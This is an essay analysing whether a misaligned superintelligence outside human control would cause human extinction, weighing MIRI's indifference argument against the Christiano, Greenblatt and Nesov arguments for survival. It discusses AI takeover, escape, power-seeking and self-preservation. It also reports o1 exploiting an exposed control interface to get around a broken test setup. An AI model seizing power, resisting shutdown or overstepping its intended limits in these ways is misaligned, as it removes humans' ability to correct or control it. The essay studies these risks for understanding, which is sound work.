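# Would a misaligned superintelligence outside human control necessarily cause human extinction?

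## The difference between losing control and going extinct

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual, economic and military skill. None exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one. Some of their researchers fear that it would escape human control and pursue goals nobody intended. Views on what would then happen to people range from the death of every human to long and comfortable lives under the AI's rule.

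The subject reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on X. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage in making a language model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

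The people who joined in did not all mean the same event. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which covers more than extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the board of its nonprofit that week, separated loss of control from death in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". He presents the deaths only as a possibility and doesn't say everyone would die, and his probability of 15% over three years is for the loss of control. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, credited Hubinger with at least being clear and complained that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. Lambert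 thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon's post, which had by then passed 150 million views, offered no emails, no incidents and no project that anyone could shut down. Other critics suspected the AI companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations. That motive doesn't explain Coxon's post well, since he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. It is fair to ask for evidence about the companies' conduct, but leaked emails could not settle what a superintelligence would do with humanity.

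Much of the confusion comes from the word "doom". Insiders use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the word also covers different causes, including people using powerful AI as a weapon and systems escaping their makers. Two researchers who both say "10%" may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

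Hubinger's figure is for extinction specifically, but it doesn't show how often extinction would follow a loss of control. It is the probability that, within ten years, someone builds the system, humans lose control of it, and everyone dies. If the chance of losing control of a superintelligence in that time is 80%, and AI could cause extinction in no other way, then an overall risk of 10% means that extinction follows in one case out of eight. If the chance of losing control is 20%, the same overall risk means that extinction follows half the time.

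### Terms

An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, written for governments, gives a small example. Researchers rewarded an AI for picking up a coin in a video game, and the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go to that location.

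*Loss of control* is a state in which no human can correct, stop or redirect an AI system. One example would be an AI that had copied itself onto servers in forty countries faster than anyone could delete the copies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers people who passively cede control as well as systems that actively undermine it. A government that had handed over so many decisions that it could no longer function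 without its AI would have lost control passively.

In an *AI takeover*, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the AIs honour. This definition follows Ryan Greenblatt's usage in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. For example, AIs would take over by disabling the world's armies and commandeering its power stations, but not by buying up an industry and paying what they promised.

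*Extinction* is the death of every human being. A plague that killed 99% of people would not qualify, because about 80 million would survive. Greenblatt counts extinction as a result of takeover only if the takeover causes it and it is complete within 300 years. He counts people as dead if the AI rewires them without their consent to have wildly different desires, but as alive if they agree to have their brains scanned and go on living as software.

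Under *permanent disempowerment*, humans survive but can never again decide the course of civilisation. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov describes a future in which people live as well as modest resources allow, while AIs control nearly everything else in a reachable universe of about four billion galaxies.

The broadest term is *existential catastrophe*, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if it killed no one. A person can therefore consistently think that existential catastrophe is likely and extinction is unlikely.

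Writers often blur these categories. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and gives extinction as an example, so "disempowerment" there includes cases with no survivors. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) label one school of thought the "extinction doctrine", but concede that some of its scenarios, such as the permanent subjugation of humanity, are not strictly extinction because people survive. They defend the label because extinction is the school's most common prediction and its other outcomes are about as grave and irreversible. That may be good enough for a warning to governments, but not for a reader who wants to know whether people would survive.

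### From loss of control to extinction

A loss of control could lead to a takeover, then to mass death, and finally to human extinction, but each step requires an assumption that the previous one does not establish.

Even losing control of an AI requires three conditions, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.): the AI must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity.

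An AI outside human control would take over only if it wanted much more than to be left alone and was able to win. An escaped system that just mined cryptocurrency on stolen servers would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't rule anyone. Bengio and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2025 when they wrote that the consequences of loss of control "would not necessarily be catastrophic". They compared it to computer viruses, which have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without making the internet collapse. They also observed that the routes from loss of control to catastrophe existed only "in broad strokes".

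The analogy shows that something can be beyond everyone's control while life carries on, but it shows little about superintelligence, because a virus cannot plan or outthink the people trying to remove it. An earlier version of the sentence, in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), was more guarded on this point and referred only to losing control of "some general-purpose AI systems".

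The section on loss of control in the 2026 edition includes neither the sentence nor the virus, possibly because Bengio and colleagues now cover only the severe cases, in which control is gone for good or nearly so. They write that even these cases vary in severity, and they attribute the belief in outcomes as bad as marginalisation or extinction to "some experts". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same narrow definition and says in a footnote that cases where regaining control is impossible "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe". The expected futures in that footnote still range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and would last indefinitely.

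A takeover leads to mass death only if the AI has some reason to kill, or too little reason to refrain. Greenblatt describes three ways this could happen. Killing large numbers of people might make seizing power easier or safer. The AI might want people dead, which he thinks unlikely. Or people might die as a by-product of *industrial expansion*, the very fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computing, first on Earth and then in space. Even if the AI bore humans no ill will, industry on that scale could boil the oceans or use up the living world for energy and material.

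People live on every continent and on some very remote islands, so to cause extinction an AI would need either to have a reason to hunt down the last survivors or to make the whole planet uninhabitable without sheltering anyone. According to Greenblatt, an AI that cared about humans only slightly could boil the oceans and still keep humans alive in a shelter. If the shelter held only a small fraction of people, most would die but humanity would survive. It therefore helps to distinguish the chance of extinction from *expected fatalities*, the average share of people killed, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Expected fatalities are 50% if there is an even chance that everyone dies or nobody does, and also if exactly half of humanity is certain to die, but the chance of extinction is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

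Losing control and going extinct may also happen years apart. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty.

If each event requires the one before it, the probabilities multiply:

P(extinction | loss of control) = P(takeover | loss of control) × P(mass death | takeover) × P(extinction | mass death)

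Someone who is 90% confident of each of the three links should be about 73% confident of the whole chain. If they are only 70% confident of each link, that falls to about 34%. This calculation leaves out extinctions that don't involve every link. A failed takeover could kill enormous numbers of people, and so could people who remain in full control of an AI and use it to design a pathogen.

### Certain, default or possible

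"Loss of control leads to extinction" can express three claims of different strength. The strongest is that extinction is certain, meaning that no possible course of events leaves anyone alive. A weaker claim is that extinction is the default, meaning that it happens unless something specific prevents it. The weakest is that extinction is possible.

One coherent scenario in which humans survive, however improbable, is enough to refute the claim that extinction is certain. In Nesov's scenario, AIs absorb a faint concern for human welfare from their training on human writing and then gain an overwhelming advantage. They have no use for human labour, so they have no motive to exploit anyone, and they set aside a small share of the available matter and computing power for humanity. Nothing in this scenario is contradictory, so extinction does not necessarily follow from losing control. One reader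 replied that the arrangement is fragile, since AIs that valued humans a little less would let them die out. That may be so, but fragility affects only how likely the scenario is, not whether it is coherent.

One possible exception, such as Nesov's scenario, does not refute the claim that extinction is the default. To refute it, an opponent has to show that the concern in that scenario is likely to arise and strong enough to matter.

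Someone who argues that extinction is certain can also limit the claim to a narrower case, as Nate Soares does at the start of *But why would the AI kill us?*, which concerns an AI that is "truly indifferent" to humanity. Nesov's AIs are not indifferent, so they are not a counterexample. Greenblatt accepts the narrower claim that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive, internal or external, to keep humans alive, all humans would die. But he finds it implausible to conclude from this that a takeover would make everyone's death overwhelmingly likely. Soares and Greenblatt therefore disagree largely about whether real misaligned AIs would lack any such motive.

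No story in which people survive could be evidence that extinction is impossible. Lambert can dismiss extinction as too improbable to discuss without denying that it could happen.

### Three positions

People who disagree about AI and extinction seem to differ more over mechanisms and forecasts than over values or present facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. One guest, Yann LeCun, thinks the danger is manageable, while another, Roman Yampolskiy, thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe current technology similarly, but they disagree about matters such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow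 sample, and its guests were mostly arguing about whether disaster would happen at all, but the three positions on what would follow a loss of control also disagree about mechanisms.

Soares and those who share his view expect *indifference*, meaning that the AI gives human survival no weight, for or against. They conclude that it would destroy humanity in the course of doing something else. Greenblatt and Nesov think AIs would more likely than not have some reason to keep humans alive. That reason might be no more than *slight regard*, a very small weight beside their other goals, but it could be enough because sparing people would take so few of their resources. A third camp worries more about AI that obeys. Such an AI could give one person or a very small group a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to defeat or dominate everyone else. That group could then control civilisation's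 future (*extreme power concentration*), and its control could be so entrenched that nobody could later reverse it (*lock-in*).

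## The case that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published a book in September 2025 whose title states its thesis: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the slightly more guarded claim that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". So MIRI treats extinction as the default rather than as certain, though it leaves little room for exceptions. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* (2025), guesses that MIRI puts the probability of AI wiping out humanity at around 95 to 99%.

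The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence will have goals and will pursue them persistently, working around whatever gets in the way.
2. With today's training methods, those goals will not be the ones its developers intended, and human survival will have no weight among them.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and with nobody able to interfere.
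4. People live on matter and energy that the AI could use for something else, and people left to themselves could interfere.
5. A superintelligence will be able to take what people live on, and people will be unable to stop it.
6. So it will kill everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect.

MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without giving it a thought.

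Anyone who asks what a misaligned superintelligence would do after escaping human control already accepts that it has goals, along with most of the premise about its abilities. They can still dispute whether it would give human survival no weight at all, and whether an AI indifferent to human survival would have enough reason to do something fatal to humanity.

### Why the goals would leave people out

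The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow gives the examples of a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence could understand that killing everyone is wrong and still do it, contrary to many people's hope that this understanding would stop it.

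But the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is possible too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference because of how companies make AI. Engineers train a neural network until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals directly, and it ends up with whatever goals happened to produce that behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which in effect trained humans to pass on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food.

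The book applies this to an imaginary chatbot, Mink, whose developers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, as Alexander retells it, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat with every sign of delight. With one small complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to those instead. With another, it prefers strings of gibberish that set off its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation could. Mink was trained to engage people in every version, but people survive only in the simplest one. Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point in *Its Favorite Things*, an online companion to the book's fifth chapter, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

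The analogy with evolution supports only part of this case. It shows that training can produce goals nobody intended, but not that the original goal ends up with no weight at all. People use contraception, but most still want children and love the ones they have. Whether an AI would keep a similar trace of regard for people is a separate dispute.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that an AI would want to survive, keep its final goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever those goals were. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. In 2012 he defined a convergent instrumental goal as one whose attainment would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*).

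Suppose an AI wants only to calculate as many digits of π as it can. It would stop calculating if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. It would get further with more computers, which need metal and electricity. Its goal has nothing to do with people, but people could get in the way by trying to switch it off or by living on land that contains the metal.

### Heat, sunlight, time and rivals

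Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would use the Earth as well as the asteroids, provided that it got more resources out of the Earth than it used up in extracting them. He is answering the objection that an AI might mine asteroids and leave the planet alone, since space contains far more matter and energy than Earth does.

A superintelligence would also start on Earth. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another of the book's online pages, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI could use the oceans to cool its computers until the water boiled away, and turn the planet's matter into probes bound for other stars. Soares adds that plants and animals are fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning everything alive on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's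 sunlight on the same area. By that figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would gather that much in less than a thousandth of a second, so the biosphere could matter as fuel only early on.

Surrounding the Sun is the next danger. The usual proposal is a *Dyson sphere*, in practice a swarm of orbiting solar collectors that together catch nearly all the light the Sun gives off. By default little of that light would reach Earth, which would freeze. The AI would not gain much from Earth's share. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres, so the share it intercepts is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius *d*:

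πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and people need even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which 800 gigawatts is roughly one part in 480 trillion. Crops turn at most about one percent of sunlight into food, so feeding everyone by farming would take at least a hundred times as much, or about one part in five trillion.

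Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth would take more than giving up some sunlight. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the AI would have to work to keep the gap lined up with the planet. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would make Earth lethally hot unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could probably manage all this, but that doing so would use some of its resources.

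Working around people would also lose the AI some galaxies, because it would delay launches from Earth while the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by something more like a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain it between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He thought the delay would shrink to days or hours if progress were as extremely rapid as MIRI expects. These guesses suggest that even an AI in a hurry would lose very little by keeping Earth livable. Christiano still took the danger seriously, though he found it much more plausible that fast industrial growth would ruin the climate as a by-product than that people would die from lack of sunlight.

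People might still be a threat. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another with different goals, which might be a serious competitor. Soares thinks that destroying humanity would be easier than running surveillance good enough to catch every attempt. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, thought that even several superintelligent AI police for every living person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

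However, an AI that gives human lives no weight would kill people if killing them took even slightly fewer resources than guarding them. But this motive weakens as people die. A few hundred survivors on a remote island could not make advanced computer chips, so an AI that killed only to prevent a rival might stop short of extinction.

### Why a small cost is still a cost

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, but deny that this makes it likely to do so. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, they write, yet you almost certainly don't do it. Most people don't give sugar to the nearest anthill either. An AI would devote 800 gigawatts to people only if it preferred that, or the results, to everything else it could do with that power.

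In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) compares Earth's share of the Sun's output, about one part in 2.2 billion, to the same share of a billionaire's wealth. Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, so the equivalent share is $77. Nobody expects Arnault to give $77 to some purpose merely because the sum is such a small part of his wealth. Even if he gave $77 each to purposes chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible purposes than that.

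This argument works well against the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, that superintelligence must be safe because the solar system is so large. It is much weaker against the view that an AI might care about people slightly, since Arnault would certainly pay $77 for something he wanted a little. Yudkowsky agrees, and writes that almost everything depends on the words "if he wanted to".

Soares's post covers only a truly indifferent AI. When Christiano and Shulman objected that an AI might have some small reason to keep people alive, he acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that his post alone does not show that everyone will probably die. The argument also needs the premise that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. Soares believes this because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, but he doesn't defend it in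 the post.

Indifference alone would also not lead an AI to kill everyone if its goals were modest. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk. Yudkowsky replies that if a company built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with many different goals would keep seeking energy if even one of those goals could always be served slightly better with more of it.

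His example of a persistent AI is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. During a computer-security exercise, the machine that o1 had to break into failed to start. So o1 scanned the network, found an exposed control interface, started a new copy of the machine and had it print the secret text o1 was supposed to find. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence. But o1 was trying to get a single piece of text, and its persistence doesn't show whether training would also produce goals that no finite amount of energy could satisfy.

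### The philosophers' objections

Yudkowsky begins *AGI Ruin* by taking orthogonality and instrumental convergence as settled, and tells readers who don't see why they are true to find a different introduction. Several philosophers consider instrumental convergence an open question.

Bostrom argues that an AI would probably pursue resources because they would be useful to it. Gallow objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things and might fail anyway. To predict extinction, we need to know what an AI would actually do, given the drawbacks of pursuing resources and the alternatives.

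Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. Given any two courses of action with different expected results, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options or must choose in stages, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires as they are, and towards choices that allow more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and he judges the convergence thesis "mostly false".

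The bias towards further choices can be strong, however. In one of Gallow's examples, each day brings a new prize, and Sia can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are a hundred prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, the first will be her favourite about 1% of the time, so she will wait on the first day about 99% of the time. This resembles a preference for keeping one's options open, but Gallow warns against inferring self-preservation from it. If Sia could either end the game safely or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again whenever she survived, the same bias would push her towards pulling the trigger. It's also unclear to him that killing humanity would leave her with more choices, since other agents tend to force her to make decisions.

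When Sia plans ahead, the result about pairs of actions applies to pairs of complete plans, but the danger lies in how her favourite plan begins. If a million plans start by acquiring better technology and only ten do not, her favourite will probably be among the million, even though she is no more likely to prefer any one of them to any one of the ten. Gallow reasons in much the same way about the prizes. He would add that new technology has unpredictable results, which counts against it for an agent that tends to prefer leaving less to chance. Which effect is larger depends on the details of the decision, so his mathematics does not show that a real superintelligence would leave resources alone.

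Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence. His agent also has random goals, but he asks what it would choose when one position gives it more power than another. Position A gives at least as much power as position B if the agent could bring about from A every probability distribution over final outcomes that it could bring about from B. No goal can then make B the better position. If A also allows distributions that B doesn't, some goals will make A strictly better, so the agent is more likely to choose A. If A widens the agent's options in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death.

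Most real options remove some possibilities and add others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. From one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. From another, it can raise any single outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each. Which position the agent prefers depends on its goals. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally will prefer the first position, because it then gets something it likes for certain instead of 11 times in 12. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second, because 3/12 is better than 1/9.

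This matters less for a superintelligence that could take control from everyone else. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position whatever the agent's goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents of the kind he studies, unless they can already expect a very desirable future without it or seeking it would set them back badly. He thinks convergence might be of relatively little use for predicting what agents do in a crowded world where none could get close to absolute power. His defence is therefore strongest in the situation Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

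Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power for one must come at least partly at the expense of the others. This gives an AI a reason to disempower humans, but it would need a further reason to kill them, such as wanting the sunlight they use or finding that killing them would take fewer resources than monitoring them.

Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require even goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. If they are right, people might find it easier to correct an AI while they still had control of it. Once they had lost control, this would make little difference, because an AI that drifted from one inhuman goal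 to another would still have a use for the Sun's energy.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step. He grants that power is useful and that AIs may sometimes seek it, but doubts that they would seek enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

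Neither comparison applies to an indifferent AI. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about things that the AI in the extinction argument does not. His objection works only against the premise that an AI would be indifferent.

MIRI supports that premise partly by arguing that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. A version of *The problem* posted in August 2025 adds that most states of the world it could aim for would be incompatible with human life. Thorstad criticises a related argument from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved, roughly, that if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible states of its world, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown under most shuffles, because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless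 states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, the agent would then do best by going to Dreamland under most shuffles. So either the danger is very easy to remove, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an intelligent agent will do.

Thorstad also thinks the number of possible harmful values is a poor guide to how likely an AI is to have them. He gives the example of meeting an old lady at a crossing, whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder. Most possible rankings of those options would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he only narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random, just as training does not pick an AI's values at random.

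To show that training can instil some moral sense, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. MIRI replies to such evidence that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values, and one refusal does prove very little. But Thorstad's objection to the counting argument is sound. Without that argument, the case for indifference rests mainly on the analogy with evolution and on how little engineers can see of the goals they instil. Those are good reasons to expect goals that nobody intended, but much weaker reasons to expect goals that give people no weight at all.

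## The case that a ruling AI would let humans live

Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Vladimir Nesov argue that a superintelligence would need only a very weak reason to keep people alive, because sparing humanity would take a very small part of the resources it could eventually have. If they are right, an AI could be misaligned enough to seize all power and still let people live. They do not dispute that an AI with no reason to keep people alive could let them all die.

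### What sparing people would cost

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research focus on deaths that are a by-product of industrial expansion. An AI could prevent these deaths and still use the Earth's resources. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, postpone the worst environmental damage until it had moved people in, and then continue. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Running the shelters afterwards would take very little compared with the industry of a whole solar system, so the delay is the main drawback for the AI.

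A delay costs resources because the universe is expanding. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. The volume within reach varies with the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is about three times the fall in distance:

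3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

A year's delay would lose the AI one part in 5.5 billion of the resources it could reach, and a month's delay about one part in 66 billion. Nesov uses a count of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, so a month's delay would lose the AI roughly a sixteenth of one galaxy. This agrees with Greenblatt's estimate that the loss is well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach.

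Let *s* be the weight the AI gives to human survival, as a share of the value it places on everything it could achieve. Let *c* be the share of that value it would lose by sparing people. The AI spares them if

s > c

Suppose *s* is one in a million and *c* is one in a billion. The AI then values human survival a thousand times more than the resources it requires, and would spare people even if the true value of *c* were several hundred times higher. For an indifferent AI, *s* is zero, so it would not give up any resources to spare them. Soares's conclusion about indifferent AIs and Greenblatt's about slightly caring ones follow from the same condition.

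The calculation changes if the AI minds waiting. Suppose that it loses one thousandth of everything it values by delaying a month, and that the weight *s* is still one in a million. The loss is now a thousand times greater than *s*, so the AI goes ahead and people die. It would wait at most a thousandth of a month, or about 43 minutes.

An AI like this only has to be slightly impatient, valuing things about 1.2% less for each year they are delayed. Economists usually assume a higher rate for people. Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over, since takeovers take time, and more willing to accept a deal from humans. This is a good reply if the AI wants its reward this week, but a weak one if it discounts the future by 1.2% a year, because a reward delayed by a decade-long takeover would still keep nearly nine tenths of its value.

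Competition can also increase the share of resources an AI would give up by sparing humans. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If two AIs are racing to industrialise the solar system, and pausing for a month to spare humans would lose one of them a tenth of its final share, then *c* is one in ten for that AI, even though the two together would lose almost nothing. An AI that cared only slightly about humans would not give up that much. The AIs could agree to pause together, and Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that they would do so before they boiled the oceans. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the argument that an AI could spare humans at little loss to itself becomes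 stronger.

An AI might also want people to live but never get around to saving them. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing goals that require few resources, matter extremely little to them and are unrelated to their other activities. Someone building a house may prefer that the snails on the plot survive, but still not spend an afternoon moving them. He finds such neglect plausible but unlikely in an AI, since an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better able to attend to small things.

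### Whether slight regard is worth a billionth

The condition doesn't determine how large *s* would be for an AI that cared about people slightly. One reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research post compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, an AI could prefer living humans to dead ones, other things being equal, but prefer an extra galaxy to keeping humans alive, and even a billionth of the reachable universe amounts to four galaxies.

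Another reader gave the example of an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it uses for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be a loss of 8 billion, so the AI would give up to 8 million stars to avoid it. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, a month's delay loses about 6 billion of them, so the AI would delay its expansion by only about an hour to keep people alive, although the reader thought it would slow down for them. Its *s* is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, far below the *c* of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a month's delay.

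Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, where an agent devotes a billionth of its resources to something even after learning how rich it is. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would give people nothing, because it would have no reason to favour the matter humans occupy. But he thinks people often care about more than that. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

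Greenblatt's critic called it bonkers to expect a superintelligence to give humans a fixed share of resources whatever the stakes. The critic considers this *scope insensitivity*, a human habit of ignoring quantities, and thinks a mind with that habit would be much less capable. Greenblatt doesn't find it obvious that advanced minds must value resources in proportion to their amount.

The critic is right that "slight" regard has to be very large in absolute terms if an AI treats human survival as one good among many. But an AI's regard for people could instead take the form of reluctance to kill them. Such an AI could give up a sixteenth of a galaxy to avoid killing people, knowing full well how much that is, just as a person can refuse a fortune offered for murdering a stranger. The argument that sparing humans would take only a small share of an AI's resources is therefore much stronger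 for an AI that has some restraint about what it does to others than for one that merely likes having humans around.

### Messy preferences

Christiano expects an AI to have some regard for humans because he thinks most minds have untidy preferences rather than a single simple goal. Humanity would willingly spend much more than a trillionth of the world's income, about $100 a year, on preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. A mind that had dealt with the civilisation that created it could care a little about that civilisation in many different ways. Christiano could see the probability of this falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

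He adds that training would put almost no pressure on an AI to lose such a small concern. He also says that humans, the only minds of this kind anyone has observed, use more than a millionth of their resources to give weaker creatures what they want.

People also keep billions of animals in factory farms and have driven many species extinct. Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that farmed animals suffer because people benefit from using them, and that the species now at risk are those that take a lot of resources to preserve. He argues that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and could protect them with a tiny share of its resources. Some readers were unconvinced, and one pointed to the fate of indigenous peoples. Conquerors usually wanted those peoples' land or labour, and a young AI still building its first factories would need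 land too. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that has already expanded far beyond the Earth.

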